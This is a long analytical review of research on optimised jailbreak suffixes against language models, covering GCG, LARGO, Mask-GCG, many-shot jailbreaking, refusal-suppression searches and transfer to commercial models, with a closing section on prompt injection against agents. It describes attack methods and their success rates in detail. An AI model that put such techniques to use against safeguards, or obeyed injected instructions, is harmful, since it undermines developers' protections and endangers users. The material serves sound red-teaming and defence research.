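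On 200 test requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG's ASR rose from 43.7% to 78.7%, averaged over three runs. The same changes raised the ASR of two newer GCG variants from 29.8% to 66.8% and from 64.3% to 82.7%. Suffixes found with GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat also transferred better, and their average ASR on seven other models rose from 52.5% to 69.7%. ASR rose from 43.3% to 80.5% on GPT-3.5 and from 44.8% to 56.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but only from 5.8% to 7.2% on Gemma-7B-It.

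Much of the gain came from the rule for choosing the final suffix, although the title emphasizes breadth. When Xiao and colleagues ran the same short searches but made the final choice by average loss, GCG reached 55.0% instead of 78.7%. The searches had produced better suffixes, but average loss, the usual criterion, failed to pick them out. Liao and Sun had found the same weakness two years earlier and dealt with it by trying every candidate suffix, whereas Xiao and colleagues used a better selection rule.

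With the total fixed at 500 rounds, success usually peaked at around ten initial searches, presumably because starting more searches left too few rounds to improve the best suffixes.

The exact figures warrant caution. The prompts put the optimised string before the request and end with an instruction to begin the answer with a particular phrase. Xiao and colleagues do not report how often that instruction works without the optimised string, so it is hard to tell how much the string adds. They also report that the search time on Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 471 minutes to 195, which is odd because the number of rounds was the same. A second set of experiments, with searches on Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, shows a smaller gain for GCG, from 70.5% to 81.0%, and according to a note in the paper, the standard deviations printed there are placeholders.

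## Experiments that vary the length of the attack

Two experiments gave conflicting results on whether a longer suffix makes a stronger attack. In one, the success rate rose fivefold between 50 and 300 tokens, as one would expect, since a longer suffix gives the attacker more strings to choose from. In the other, suffixes of 25 tokens did better than suffixes of 60. The experiments used very different search methods, which probably explains much of the conflict.

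### Changing the length and keeping the method

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) used an attack that needs access to the model's token probabilities but not its gradients or weights. It puts the request into a handwritten template, adds a suffix and changes the suffix at random, keeping a change if it makes the response more likely to begin with a chosen word, such as "Sure". With several restarts allowed and GPT-4 as the judge, the attack reached an ASR of 100% on 12 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and three sizes of Llama-2-Chat.

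Andriushchenko and colleagues also tried different suffix lengths on Gemma-7B, an open model from Google, with 1,000 search steps for each. Suffixes of about 25 tokens worked best, and those of 60 worked worst. The researchers say that more positions make the search harder and that, with a long suffix, the model's answer tends to drift away from the request. The search doesn't account for this drift because it uses only the first word of the answer.

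*Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025) cites a benchmark, apparently *Bag of Tricks* by Xu, Liu and Liu (2024), in which the attack success rate (ASR) first rose with suffix length and then levelled off. It gives this as background for its own attack, which puts a single optimised token in front of a prompt written by another language model. Generating the whole attack took about 18 to 20 seconds on Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B. The benchmark result is a reason to avoid very long suffixes, but it doesn't support using very short ones, because ASR was still rising at short lengths. The printed example of a "single token" also includes a run of filler punctuation, and the rest of the prompt may account for most of the attack's success.

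*Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) tested GCG itself at two attack lengths on 50 AdvBench requests, with 250 rounds of search and a word list to judge the responses.

| Target model | 20 tokens | 30 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 58% | 64% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 74% | 80% |
| Vicuna-7B | 98% | 100% |

The 30-token suffix did better than the 20-token one on all three models, but only by three requests on two of them and one on the third. The 95% confidence interval for the 20-token result on Llama-2-13B-Chat runs from about 62% to 86%, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The average search also took 20% longer with 30 tokens.

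Li, Wang and Mao (2025), in *LARGO*, found a much larger effect. Their method avoids searching over tokens by working with embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent tokens internally:

1. Add a fixed number of positions after the request and fill them with numbers instead of words. Follow the gradient to adjust all of them at once, until an affirmative opening becomes probable.
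2. Have the same model put those numbers into words. This gives a fluent paragraph of the same length in tokens.
3. Add the paragraph to the request and test it. If it fails, turn it back into numbers and start again from there, up to 15 times.

On AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, success rose with every increase in length.

| Suffix length | ASR |
|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 13.0% |
| 100 tokens | 19.5% |
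| 200 tokens | 42.0% |
| 300 tokens | 65.0% |

The curve shows no sign of levelling off, and Li and colleagues suggest that suffixes longer than 300 tokens could do better still.

The judge was fairly lenient, though. It counted any answer that contained keywords from the request and no stock refusal phrase as a success. When Li and colleagues rescored the 200-token results with StrongREJECT, the ASR fell from 42% to 28%. They did not rescore the other lengths, so nobody knows how steep the curve would be under a strict judge. In several of the successful attacks they print, the answer mixes the request with the unrelated subject of the suffix. This looks like the drift that Andriushchenko and colleagues described, and a keyword check would miss it.

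To test whether any long, irrelevant paragraph could confuse a model into complying, Li and colleagues turned random numbers into fluent paragraphs, with no optimisation. These worked on 2% of requests, compared with 42% for optimised paragraphs, so length alone does little. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the optimised attack gets up to 15 tries per request and Li and colleagues do not say whether the random one did. If the random attack got only one try, 15 independent tries at the same 2% rate would succeed on 26% of requests.

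Li and colleagues also ran GCG with 200-token suffixes, and it reached a 39% success rate, almost as high as their own method, LARGO, at that length. With a single universal suffix of 200 tokens, GCG worked on 9.5% of new requests and LARGO on 22%. Zou and colleagues had reached 84% on the same model with a universal GCG suffix of the standard length. The extra tokens may not explain GCG's lower result, because the new search used 10 training requests instead of 25. It also had the same number of training rounds as LARGO, which may be far fewer than GCG normally needs.

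### Removing tokens from a finished suffix

If most of the tokens in a suffix do nothing, an attacker could simply delete them. Mask-GCG tests this by giving each of the L tokens a weight pᵢ between 0 and 1 and multiplying the token's embedding by it. The search then minimises

GCG's loss + λ × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_L) / L

where the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes every weight down, so a weight stays high only if the token helps to lower GCG's loss. The method deletes tokens whose weights fall below a threshold and restores them if the loss goes up.

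Pruning could remove only a few tokens from GCG suffixes, on average 4.1% of a 20-token suffix (less than one token) and 7.5% of a 30-token suffix (just over two). The largest reduction was from 30 tokens to 18. The average attack success rate stayed at 77% for 20-token suffixes and fell from 81% to 78% for 30-token suffixes, which is within the margin of error. Punctuation and function words tended to get low weights.

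The share of removable tokens rose with length for GCG, as expected if extra tokens bring diminishing returns. But for suffixes from AmpleGCG, Liao and Sun's generator, it fell from 4.5% to 3.5%.

Nearly every token was needed in Mu and colleagues' experiments, which seems more striking than the redundancy they report. A fresh search for a 10-token suffix might still work just as well, because GCG chose the 20 tokens together and each may matter only in combination with the others. Some of the tokens they kept may also have been unnecessary, because their method restores any token whose deletion raises the loss, and the loss is a poor guide to whether an attack succeeds.

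### Attacks that add only a few tokens

In *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025) accept any answer that complies with the request, whatever its wording, rather than aiming for one fixed opening such as "Sure, here is". Their search starts with the plain request and adds one token at a time, using only tokens to which the model itself assigns a high probability. It stops when the HarmBench classifier labels an answer as compliant. The resulting attack string reads like an ordinary continuation of the request and is usually very short.

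The paper gives two figures for the attack's length. In one table, the average number of added tokens ranges from 1.34 to 2.61 across ten models. Another table lists the length as "<10" tokens, compared with 20 for GCG, about 60 for AutoDAN (a method that evolves handwritten prompts) and about 480 for the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues. Lian and colleagues do not explain the difference. The "<10" is presumably a rough upper limit, since several of the printed examples have six or more tokens.

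The 480 tokens must include the handwritten template, because the optimised suffix in that attack has only about 25 tokens. The attack is therefore short if one counts only the suffix, but long if one counts everything the attacker added.

The very short averages also come only from models on which the attack never failed. Their answers to plain requests show that these models were weak even before the attack.

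| Target model | Plain request | GCG | Semantic Representation Attack | Average tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling 7B | 76.0% | 84.5% | 100% | 1.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.0% | 91.5% | 100% | 1.56 |
| Koala 7B | 51.8% | 79.8% | 100% | 1.74 |
| Vicuna 7B | 36.8% | 85.0% | 100% | 2.18 |
| Vicuna 13B | 28.3% | 87.5% | 100% | 2.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7% | 15.7% | 45.0% | not reported |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5% | 46.3% | 30.3% | not reported |

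The more often a model complied with plain harmful requests, the fewer tokens the attack had to add. This pattern held almost without exception across the ten models with a reported attack length. When a model already complies with three quarters of harmful requests, one extra token may not need to change its behavior much. On Llama 2 7B, which almost always refuses, the short attack did worse than GCG's 20-token attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, it did much better than GCG, and Lian and colleagues report that more search raised its attack success rate on that model to over 80%.

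The attack may add few tokens, but its search could try up to 25,000 candidate strings per request. Most successes needed far fewer. The same classifier appears to stop the search and decide whether the attack succeeded, so a mistake by the classifier can end the search and count as a success. Even rare mistakes can add up over so many tries. The 30% score on Llama 2 suggests that they do not add up very fast in practice, but some of the 100% scores may be a little too high.

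### Filling the prompt with examples

Many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil and colleagues described in 2024, by contrast uses a very long prompt. The attacker fills it with invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and puts the real request at the end. The model tends to continue the pattern. The effect grows with the number of examples according to a power law, so each doubling brings the same proportional gain. Going from 100 examples to 200 therefore brings the same proportional gain as going from 10 to 20, but adds ten times as many tokens.

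This curve is hard to compare with the ones for suffixes, because each extra example is a complete demonstration of the behaviour the attacker wants, while each extra suffix token is a position that a search must fill with a useful value.

### Why the curves disagree

Let L*(m) be the lowest loss that any suffix of at most m tokens can reach. Raising m can't make L*(m) worse, because all the shorter suffixes remain available. But no search tries every suffix. One with a budget of B candidates finds a suffix with

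loss = L*(m) + shortfall(m, B)

The shortfall is how much worse the suffix found by the search is than the best one that exists. It usually grows with the length m, because there are more suffixes to search, and shrinks as the budget B increases. Longer suffixes help only while L*(m) falls faster than the shortfall grows.

If each of the 1,000 steps on Gemma-7B tried a new token at one position, each position would get 40 tries with 25 tokens but only about 17 with 60 tokens. GCG also searches longer suffixes less thoroughly. With the settings that Mu and colleagues used, it shortlists 256 swaps per position and tests 512 swaps in total per round, which is 10% of the shortlist for a 20-token suffix and 1% for a 200-token suffix.

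LARGO largely avoids this problem. The gradient adjusts every position at once, so a longer suffix does not need proportionally more steps, and the extra positions mostly add capacity. Many-shot jailbreaking does not involve searching for tokens. These are also the two attacks that kept improving as they got longer.

The Semantic Representation Attack tends to produce short strings, because each added token multiplies the number of strings to test. In some of their experiments, Lian and colleagues used a threshold that lets through at most 20 candidate tokens at each position. If 20 always passed, there would be 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 strings of up to three tokens and another 160,000 of four, so a budget of 25,000 would run out partway through the four-token strings. Usually fewer tokens pass, so some strings get longer, but the budget still favours short ones. The method's short strings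 are therefore partly a result of how it searches, and a longer string might have worked on the requests where it failed.

If this account is right, the best length should increase with the budget, and 60 tokens might do better than 25 on Gemma-7B after enough steps. None of these experiments varied length and budget together, so the prediction remains untested. Fu and colleagues tested suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens, but to study models trained to resist them. A bigger budget would also not stop the answers from drifting, because a search that scores only the first words may find a long suffix with a low loss and a useless answer.

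### Comparing attacks by the computation they use

Counting tries makes very different attacks look equally costly. One round of GCG runs the model on hundreds of candidates, while trying a template runs it once. Some researchers therefore count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual sums and multiplications that the computer performs. A common estimate for running a model once is

FLOPs ≈ 2 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

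so the length of the attack affects its cost directly. In the GCG runs by Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, the request and a 20-token suffix together came to about 100 tokens. A 200-token suffix would bring the total to about 280, nearly tripling the cost of every candidate, in addition to making the search harder.

Ehghaghi and colleagues compared three attacks on 200 HarmBench requests, with up to ten steps each. GCG used a 20-token suffix. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the whole prompt after seeing the target's reply. The third attack picks one of eight handwritten templates at random. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with compute in TFLOPs (trillions of floating-point operations).

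| Attack | Computation to succeed on half the requests | ASR after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 399.7 TFLOPs | 73% |
| PAIR | 38.9 TFLOPs | 97% |
| Templates | 22.8 TFLOPs | 94% |

GCG needed ten times as much computation as PAIR. However, it tested only 128 candidates per step, or 1,280 in ten steps, compared with about 256,000 in the original experiments. By the paper's formula, one GCG step on this model takes roughly 200 TFLOPs, so GCG succeeded on half the requests after a few steps. GCG changes one token per step, so most of the suffix was still filler at that point. The model must have been close to complying anyway, or the judge, a small Llama model, was lenient. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how GCG would do with a full search on a model that firmly refuses.

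The exact ratios also deserve little weight, because the formula adds about 30 TFLOPs for the judge at every try, which is more than the 22.8 TFLOPs listed for templates in the table. Ehghaghi and colleagues may have interpolated between zero tries and one to get the lower figure.

The gap between attacks also depends on how developers trained the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. PAIR's ASR fell from 98% to 75%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. Training that protects against readable prompts may not protect against optimised suffixes, and may even make them more effective.

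In a broader comparison, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, measured four kinds of attack on the same scale. One kind optimises a string, another has a language model refine its own prompts, a third samples many versions and selects among them, and the last evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. For each attack they fitted a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly at first and then flattens out. In its simplest form it is

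success = S × (1 − e^(−C/C₀))

where C is the computation spent, S is the ceiling and C₀ sets the speed. At C = C₀ the attack has reached 63% of its ceiling, and at three times that amount 95%. Separating speed from ceiling is useful because a ranking at one budget mixes up the two. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) also found that attacks succeed more often with more computation, mainly on classification tasks.

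Attacks that rewrite the prompt in plain language tended to achieve the most for a given amount of computation. To find out why, Wang and colleagues compared single updates from the same prompt and found that rewrites made more progress than optimisation steps. A rewrite can change the whole framing of a request at once, whereas a GCG step changes one token. They also found that misinformation was easier to elicit than other kinds of harmful content, so the choice of requests affects how much computation an attack appears to need.

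Short attacks can be quick to find, because the time needed depends more on how a method searches than on how long its strings are. Lian and colleagues gave several methods equal time on one graphics card. After 15 seconds per request on Vicuna 7B, their own attack, which adds the fewest tokens, had succeeded on 95.8% of AdvBench requests, compared with 75.2% for AutoDAN and 43.9% for GCG. After 60 seconds the figures were 97.5%, 79.0% and 73.7%. AutoDAN, which adds about 60 tokens, was well ahead of GCG early on but gained little from the extra time.

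Work done in advance is harder to count. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that pasting a jailbreak from a ready-made list would count as zero FLOPs. It raises the same objection to the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues, because the count leaves out some of the work behind their prepared templates and suffixes. It also argues that such material is of limited value because developers are likely to patch newer models against it. A universal suffix raises the same counting problem, since anyone can reuse it without repeating the work of finding it.

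If an attacker can reach the target only through a company's service, the number of messages may matter more than the computation. *Fair ASR* (2026) gave 11 attacks the same number of calls to the target and found that their ranking changed with the budget. Simple attacks were often competitive with elaborate ones. The paper notes that counting calls leaves out the tokens in each message, the price of the service and the human work that went into the templates. A long many-shot prompt and a request with two extra words would each count as one call.

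The ranking can also reverse on a newer model. In *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), attacks that adapt to the target's replies succeeded on GPT-4 71.5% of the time, compared with 45.0% for attacks that send independent variations. On GPT-5.1, the adaptive attacks succeeded 26.8% of the time and the independent variations 50.9%. This may be because feedback helps only when a model's refusals reveal something useful. Most of the length experiments used open models from 2023 and 2024, so their results may not carry over to current models.

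### Which results can be compared

The table below lists the main results on Llama 2 7B, plus two on Qwen2.5-7B. Length is the number of tokens added to the request.

| Source and method | Length | Tries or search budget per request | Model | Judge | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues, GCG | 20 | up to 250 rounds | Llama 2 7B | word list | 58% |
| Mu and colleagues, GCG | 30 | up to 250 rounds | Llama 2 7B | word list | 64% |
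| Li and colleagues, LARGO | 50 | up to 15 suffixes | Llama 2 7B | word list and request keywords | 13% |
| Li and colleagues, LARGO | 200 | up to 15 suffixes | Llama 2 7B | word list and request keywords | 42% |
| Li and colleagues, LARGO | 300 | up to 15 suffixes | Llama 2 7B | word list and request keywords | 65% |
| Li and colleagues, GCG | 200 | same number of rounds as LARGO | Llama 2 7B | word list and request keywords | 39% |
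| Lian and colleagues, Semantic Representation Attack | under 10 | up to 25,000 candidates | Llama 2 7B | HarmBench classifier | 30.3% |
| Lian and colleagues, GCG | 20 | not stated | Llama 2 7B | HarmBench classifier | 46.3% |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues, template and random search | about 480, of which about 25 optimised | search with restarts | Llama 2 7B | GPT-4 | 100% |
| Ehghaghi and colleagues, GCG | 20 | 10 rounds | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | 73% |
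| Ehghaghi and colleagues, templates | not stated | 10 templates | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | 94% |

Only rows from the same source use the same requests and judge. The three LARGO rows differ only in length, as do the two from Mu and colleagues, so only these two groups measure the effect of length. The LARGO and GCG rows at 200 tokens compare two methods at one length. The pairs from Lian and colleagues and from Ehghaghi and colleagues compare attacks that differ in length, search and computation.

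Comparisons across sources can mislead. GCG scores 58% with 20 tokens in one row and 39% with 200 in another, but suffix length may not explain the gap, because the two experiments also differed in their requests, judges and search budgets. Even at its standard length, GCG's success rate varied from 13.5% to 66% between studies of this model.

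## Transfer tests: does a suffix work on other requests and other models?

An attacker who finds a suffix using one request and a downloaded model would like to reuse it on other requests and on commercial models. A small minority of suffixes work on most other requests. Transfer to other models is more disputed, and depends heavily on how developers trained the target model and how many suffixes the attacker can try.

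### Suffixes found on a single request

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, ran GCG separately on each of 50 AdvBench requests, with the usual 20 tokens and 500 rounds. They then tried every suffix on all 50 requests, with a Llama Guard classifier as the judge. Let J(q, s) be 1 if suffix s works on request q and 0 if it fails, and let sᵢ be the suffix found on request qᵢ. They compared three rates:

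- the rate on a suffix's own request, (J(q₁, s₁) + … + J(q₅₀, s₅₀)) / 50
- the average of J over all 2,500 pairs of a request and a suffix
- the rate of the best suffix, meaning the highest value of (J(q₁, s) + … + J(q₅₀, s)) / 50 that any of the 50 suffixes reaches

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the suffixes worked on their own requests 34% of the time, but the best one worked on 88% of all 50 requests. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a newer model that GCG rarely breaks, the two figures were 2% and 18%. (The early workshop version, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, gives 92% for the best suffix on Llama-2, which is the figure people sometimes quote.)

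Huang and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of suffixes are strongly universal. This fits Wang and Qi's finding, on the same Llama-2 model, that 9 of 100 ordinary GCG suffixes worked on more than 80% of other requests.

A suffix found for one request can work better on a second request than the suffix found for that second request, so the search must often fall well short of the best possible suffix. Luck is part of the reason. When Huang and colleagues repeated the search with ten random seeds, suffixes found on the same request varied a lot in how many other requests they worked on. The choice of request also mattered, since the five requests that had produced the best suffixes again produced better ones than the five that had produced the worst.

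They also suspect that the fixed affirmative opening is a poor target for some requests, and that aiming at a different request's opening works better. The best suffix had sometimes failed on its own request. On Llama-3, for example, one such suffix worked on 18% of the 50 requests, while suffixes that had succeeded on their own requests worked on at most 6%.

### What choosing the best of 50 does to the rate

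The highest of 50 scores is usually too high, because the winner tends to have been lucky. Suppose that all 50 suffixes really worked on 34% of requests. Their measured scores on 50 requests would still vary, with a standard deviation of

√(0.34 × 0.66 / 50) ≈ 6.7 percentage points

and the highest of 50 such scores would on average be about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, or 49%. Choosing the winner would thus add 15 points even if no suffix were better than another. It would not get anywhere near 88%, though, so some suffixes really are much better than others.

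Huang and colleagues took the suffix that had scored 88% on Llama-2 and tried it on 50 requests from a different dataset, where it scored 80%. Zou and colleagues' universal suffix, which came from one search on 25 requests, scored 88% on those requests and 84% on new ones. The two approaches therefore seem about equally effective on this model, although the judges differed. They also need broadly similar amounts of computation, since 50 searches on one request each take about twice as much as one search that scores every candidate on 25 requests.

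The bigger problem with quoting the best of 50 is that it is an unusual suffix. A table by Huang and colleagues gives averages over what appear to be the suffixes from all five of their source models. The average suffix worked on about 1.4 of the 50 requests to Llama-2, or 3%, while the five best averaged 61%. The paper also claims, surprisingly, that the average suffix does better across all requests than suffixes do on their own requests, which is hard to reconcile with the table. Even if every success on Llama-2 came from the one-fifth of suffixes made on that model, those would average only 14%, well below 34%.

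Other tests of generalisation have used universal searches from the start. In *SlotGCG* (2026), which inserts the optimised tokens at chosen positions in the request, tokens found on 50 requests to Vicuna-7B worked on most of 388 new ones. *FlipJev* includes a harder test, which moves suffixes for decision models between nine datasets. Each dataset has a different question, so the task and the documents are both new. The moved suffixes flipped 18% of decisions on average, compared with 43% on new documents from their own dataset, but the results varied widely. In 11 of the 72 pairings of datasets, the suffix flipped at least half of the decisions.

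### A search that also suppresses refusal

Huang and colleagues suspected that the best suffixes switch off refusal in general rather than forcing one particular answer, so they changed the search objective to also penalize internal activity associated with refusing. They also had the model itself generate the target answer, with that activity suppressed. When each suffix was tested on the request it was made for, the success rate on Llama-3 rose from 2% to 58%.

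They then chose the best suffix on 50 requests and tested it on 50 others, with one try each. All the suffixes came from Llama-3. The table includes AutoDAN, which evolves longer, handwritten prompts. The last column shows results for a copy of Llama-3 protected by circuit breakers, the defence that had stopped AmpleGCG-Plus on all 100 test requests.

| Search method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama-3 with circuit breakers |
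|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% | not reported |
| GCG with refusal penalty | 86% | 30% | 22% | 74% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 56% | 34% |
| AutoDAN with refusal penalty | 90% | 52% | 76% | 46% |

The abstract reports a 76% success rate on GPT-4o, but that attack builds on a handwritten prompt, and AutoDAN reached 56% without the penalty. A 20-token suffix reached 22%, still a large improvement on 2%. The longer attack also worked on models that reason before they answer, including OpenAI's o1-mini (54% of requests) and o3-mini (66%).

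The results against circuit breakers vary even more, depending on the requests, the judge and the version of the attack. On 200 HarmBench requests, with the HarmBench classifier as the judge, the AutoDAN version succeeded on 25% with one suffix and on 65% when a request counted if any of 50 suffixes worked. Ordinary GCG had scored 2.5% in the original tests of the defence, even with access to the protected model's weights. The workshop abstract reports 96% for an earlier version of the attack.

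Suffixes made on an unprotected model worked better against the protected model than a search run directly on it. A defence may therefore look strong only because the search got stuck. Huang and colleagues recommend that anyone testing a defence also try suffixes found on other requests and other models.

### The dispute over transfer to other models

Zou and colleagues described their results on GPT-3.5 and other models as the first "reliable transfer" of automatically generated universal jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues also report transfer with plain GCG, but the rates depend heavily on the target. Each figure in the table below is the highest that any of 50 suffixes reached. The last column gives a range because the paper's tables are inconsistent about which figures belong to which of the three models.

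| Model used in the search | Best suffix on Llama-2 | Best suffix on Llama-3 | Best suffix on two Mistral models and Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 88% | 0% | 34% to 80% |
| Llama-3 | 0% | 18% | 26% to 94% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 4% | 0% | 82% to 100% |
| Mistral v0.2 | 2% | 2% | 80% to 92% |
| Vicuna | 2% | 2% | 42% to 82% |

Suffixes often transferred to the three models with weaker safety training but almost never to Llama-2 or Llama-3, even with 50 to choose from. Among the commercial models, GPT-3.5 was much more vulnerable than GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The best suffix from Mistral v0.1 worked on 92% of requests to GPT-3.5, and the best from Llama-2 worked on 50%. No suffix from any of the five models worked on more than 10% of requests to GPT-4, GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini.

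These figures are also generous to the attacker, who would have to try all 50 suffixes on the target to find the best one. When each suffix was used only on its own request, the Llama-2 suffixes worked on 2% of requests to GPT-3.5 rather than 50%.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They used "universal" to mean that a suffix works across models, which is called "transferable" here. They repeated Zou and colleagues' searches on the Vicuna and Guanaco models, with three suffixes for each set of source models, and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. They measured the rise in ASR over the plain request, so that a model that already complies without a suffix does not count as a success for the attack.

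The suffixes transferred to some models, such as MPT-7B-Chat, but not to others. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and Starling-7B-beta, the average rise in attack success rate (ASR) was zero. Developers had trained all three on preference comparisons, which are judgements about which of two answers is better. Searching for suffixes on such models did not help much either. None of the resulting suffixes transferred to Llama-2-7B-Chat or its 13B version, even from one to the other. Searching directly on the 13B model raised its ASR by only 4 percentage points on average.

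Models trained only on example answers were much easier to attack. The most informative case is a model that Meade and colleagues made by training the base version of Llama-2-7B on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. This copy seemed about as safe as the original on plain requests, giving harmful answers to 0.2% of them on average over five test sets. But GCG broke the copy within the first few rounds and took much longer to break the original.

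This comparison is fairly well controlled, because the two models share a base. The wider claim about preference training is less secure, because Llama-2-7B-Chat also received an unusual amount of safety training. Preference training alone clearly doesn't guarantee safety. Starling models are also trained on preferences, but the Starling 7B model that Lian and colleagues tested complied with 76% of plain harmful requests. The content of the preference data presumably matters at least as much as its use.

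Meade and colleagues also found that suffixes transfer to new requests. Those that broke models trained on example answers worked on requests about hate speech and controversial topics that had not appeared in the search. On four such models, the attack success rate (ASR) rose even more on 25 new AdvBench requests than on the 25 used to find the suffix.

*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* first appeared under a stronger title, though the text of that version was already more careful than the title. It claimed that most GCG searches don't find a good suffix, and that a suffix usually fails on a majority of other models. It did not deny that transferable suffixes exist, and it reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

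Much of the disagreement arises because one study averaged the results of three suffixes and the other chose the best of 50. If 10% of searches produce a strong suffix, three searches have a 73% chance (0.9³) of producing none, while 50 searches have a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of producing at least one. The true share may differ for the searches by Meade and colleagues, which used 25 requests at once, but any small share would produce the same gap. The best suffix is more relevant to an attacker with time to run many searches, while the average is more useful to a developer who wants to know how a typical search will do.

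There is little dispute that plain GCG suffixes transfer poorly to well-defended models. Both studies found almost no transfer to Llama-2, and later work is broadly consistent with this. *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to improve transfer by removing unnecessary constraints from the search, but still describes the transferability of jailbreaks as limited. In *AnchorRep* (2026), even a GCG search run directly on Llama-3-8B succeeded on only 5% of requests, compared with 77% on a Mistral model.

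### Which properties predict transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for measurable properties that distinguish suffixes that transfer from those that don't. For each of four small open models, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 requests from JailbreakBench. They tested each of the resulting 10,000 suffixes per model on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 pairs per model. A Llama-3 model with 70 billion parameters judged the answers, and in a check its judgments matched human labels 98.65% of the time.

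Three of the properties use the refusal direction. To find it, one records the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the end of many harmful and many harmless requests, and subtracts the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Call the result r, and let a(x) be the activations at the end of request x. Ball and colleagues measured:

- how strongly the plain request points towards refusal, a(x) · r
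- how far the suffix pushes it back, a(x) · r − a(x + s) · r
- how far the suffix moves the activations at right angles to r

They also measured how similar in meaning the new request is to the one GCG used to find the suffix. The table shows how an increase of one standard deviation in each property, taken alone, multiplies the odds that a suffix works on a new request. The figures are converted from the paper's regression coefficients.

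| Property | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push away from refusal | 13 | 18 | 35 | 3.6 |
| Shift at right angles | 4.2 | 1.1 | 13 | 2.9 |
| Request points towards refusal | no clear effect | 0.2 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Similarity to the original request | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

If a suffix has a 5% chance of working on a request to Qwen, increasing its push by one standard deviation raises that chance to about 41%. On Llama-3.2, the same increase would raise it to only 16%. Similarity between requests explains less than 5% of the variation in success in the paper's models, so a suffix found on a request about one kind of harm may work just as well on a request about another.

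The results change somewhat when a single statistical model includes all three properties based on the refusal direction. The push remains important for every language model. A request that points more strongly towards refusal now has clearly lower odds of transfer on Qwen, Vicuna and Llama-2, with multipliers of 0.28, 0.008 and 0.25. This makes sense because a request's final position along the refusal direction is its starting position minus the push, so if the push is held fixed, a request that starts further along also ends further along. The shift at right angles becomes much less important, and on Vicuna and Llama-2 it slightly lowers the odds.

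There is less data on transfer between models. Suffixes from Llama-3.2 worked on Qwen more often than the reverse, and a larger push again raised their odds of working there, this time by a factor of 3.8. Suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama-3.2 so rarely that no property had a clear effect.

Some of this is prediction only in a loose sense, because measuring the push requires running the target model on the request and suffix together until just before it answers. By then, whether the model will refuse may be largely determined. The measurement also requires access to the model's weights, and an attacker with that access could simply let the model finish its answer.

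Ball and colleagues also tried to use the findings. When they changed GCG's objective to reward a larger push, the share of successful pairs on Llama-3.2 rose from 1.4% to at most 2.1%. Rewarding a shift at right angles raised it from 1.5% to at most 2.7%, though with only 2,000 pairs for each setting. They also rephrased requests to change how strongly the requests pointed towards refusal, but this correlated only weakly with success (−0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama-3.2). The gains from changing the objective are real but small, and each is the best of six settings tried. Huang and colleagues got much larger gains by penalising refusal activity, but they used a different model and activations from every layer.

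### Tests on newer models

Evidence on how well short optimised strings work against commercial models from 2025 is limited and mixed. Suffixes that Xiao and colleagues found on Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 56.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but the attack also used an instruction on how to begin the answer.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested GPT-5 with a different kind of attack, prompt injection, in which the attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page, hoping that an AI agent will read it and carry it out. They used GCG to optimise tokens before and after this instruction. A program then checked whether the agent had taken the action, such as sending an email, so most of the usual doubts about judges don't apply.

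The optimised strings worked 24.1% of the time on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. An attack called TAP, in which one language model writes and refines the injection, succeeded 45.2% of the time. Attacks optimised over several tasks also worked on new tasks, but strings from the small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. TAP, which could query GPT-5 directly, succeeded against it about 5% of the time.

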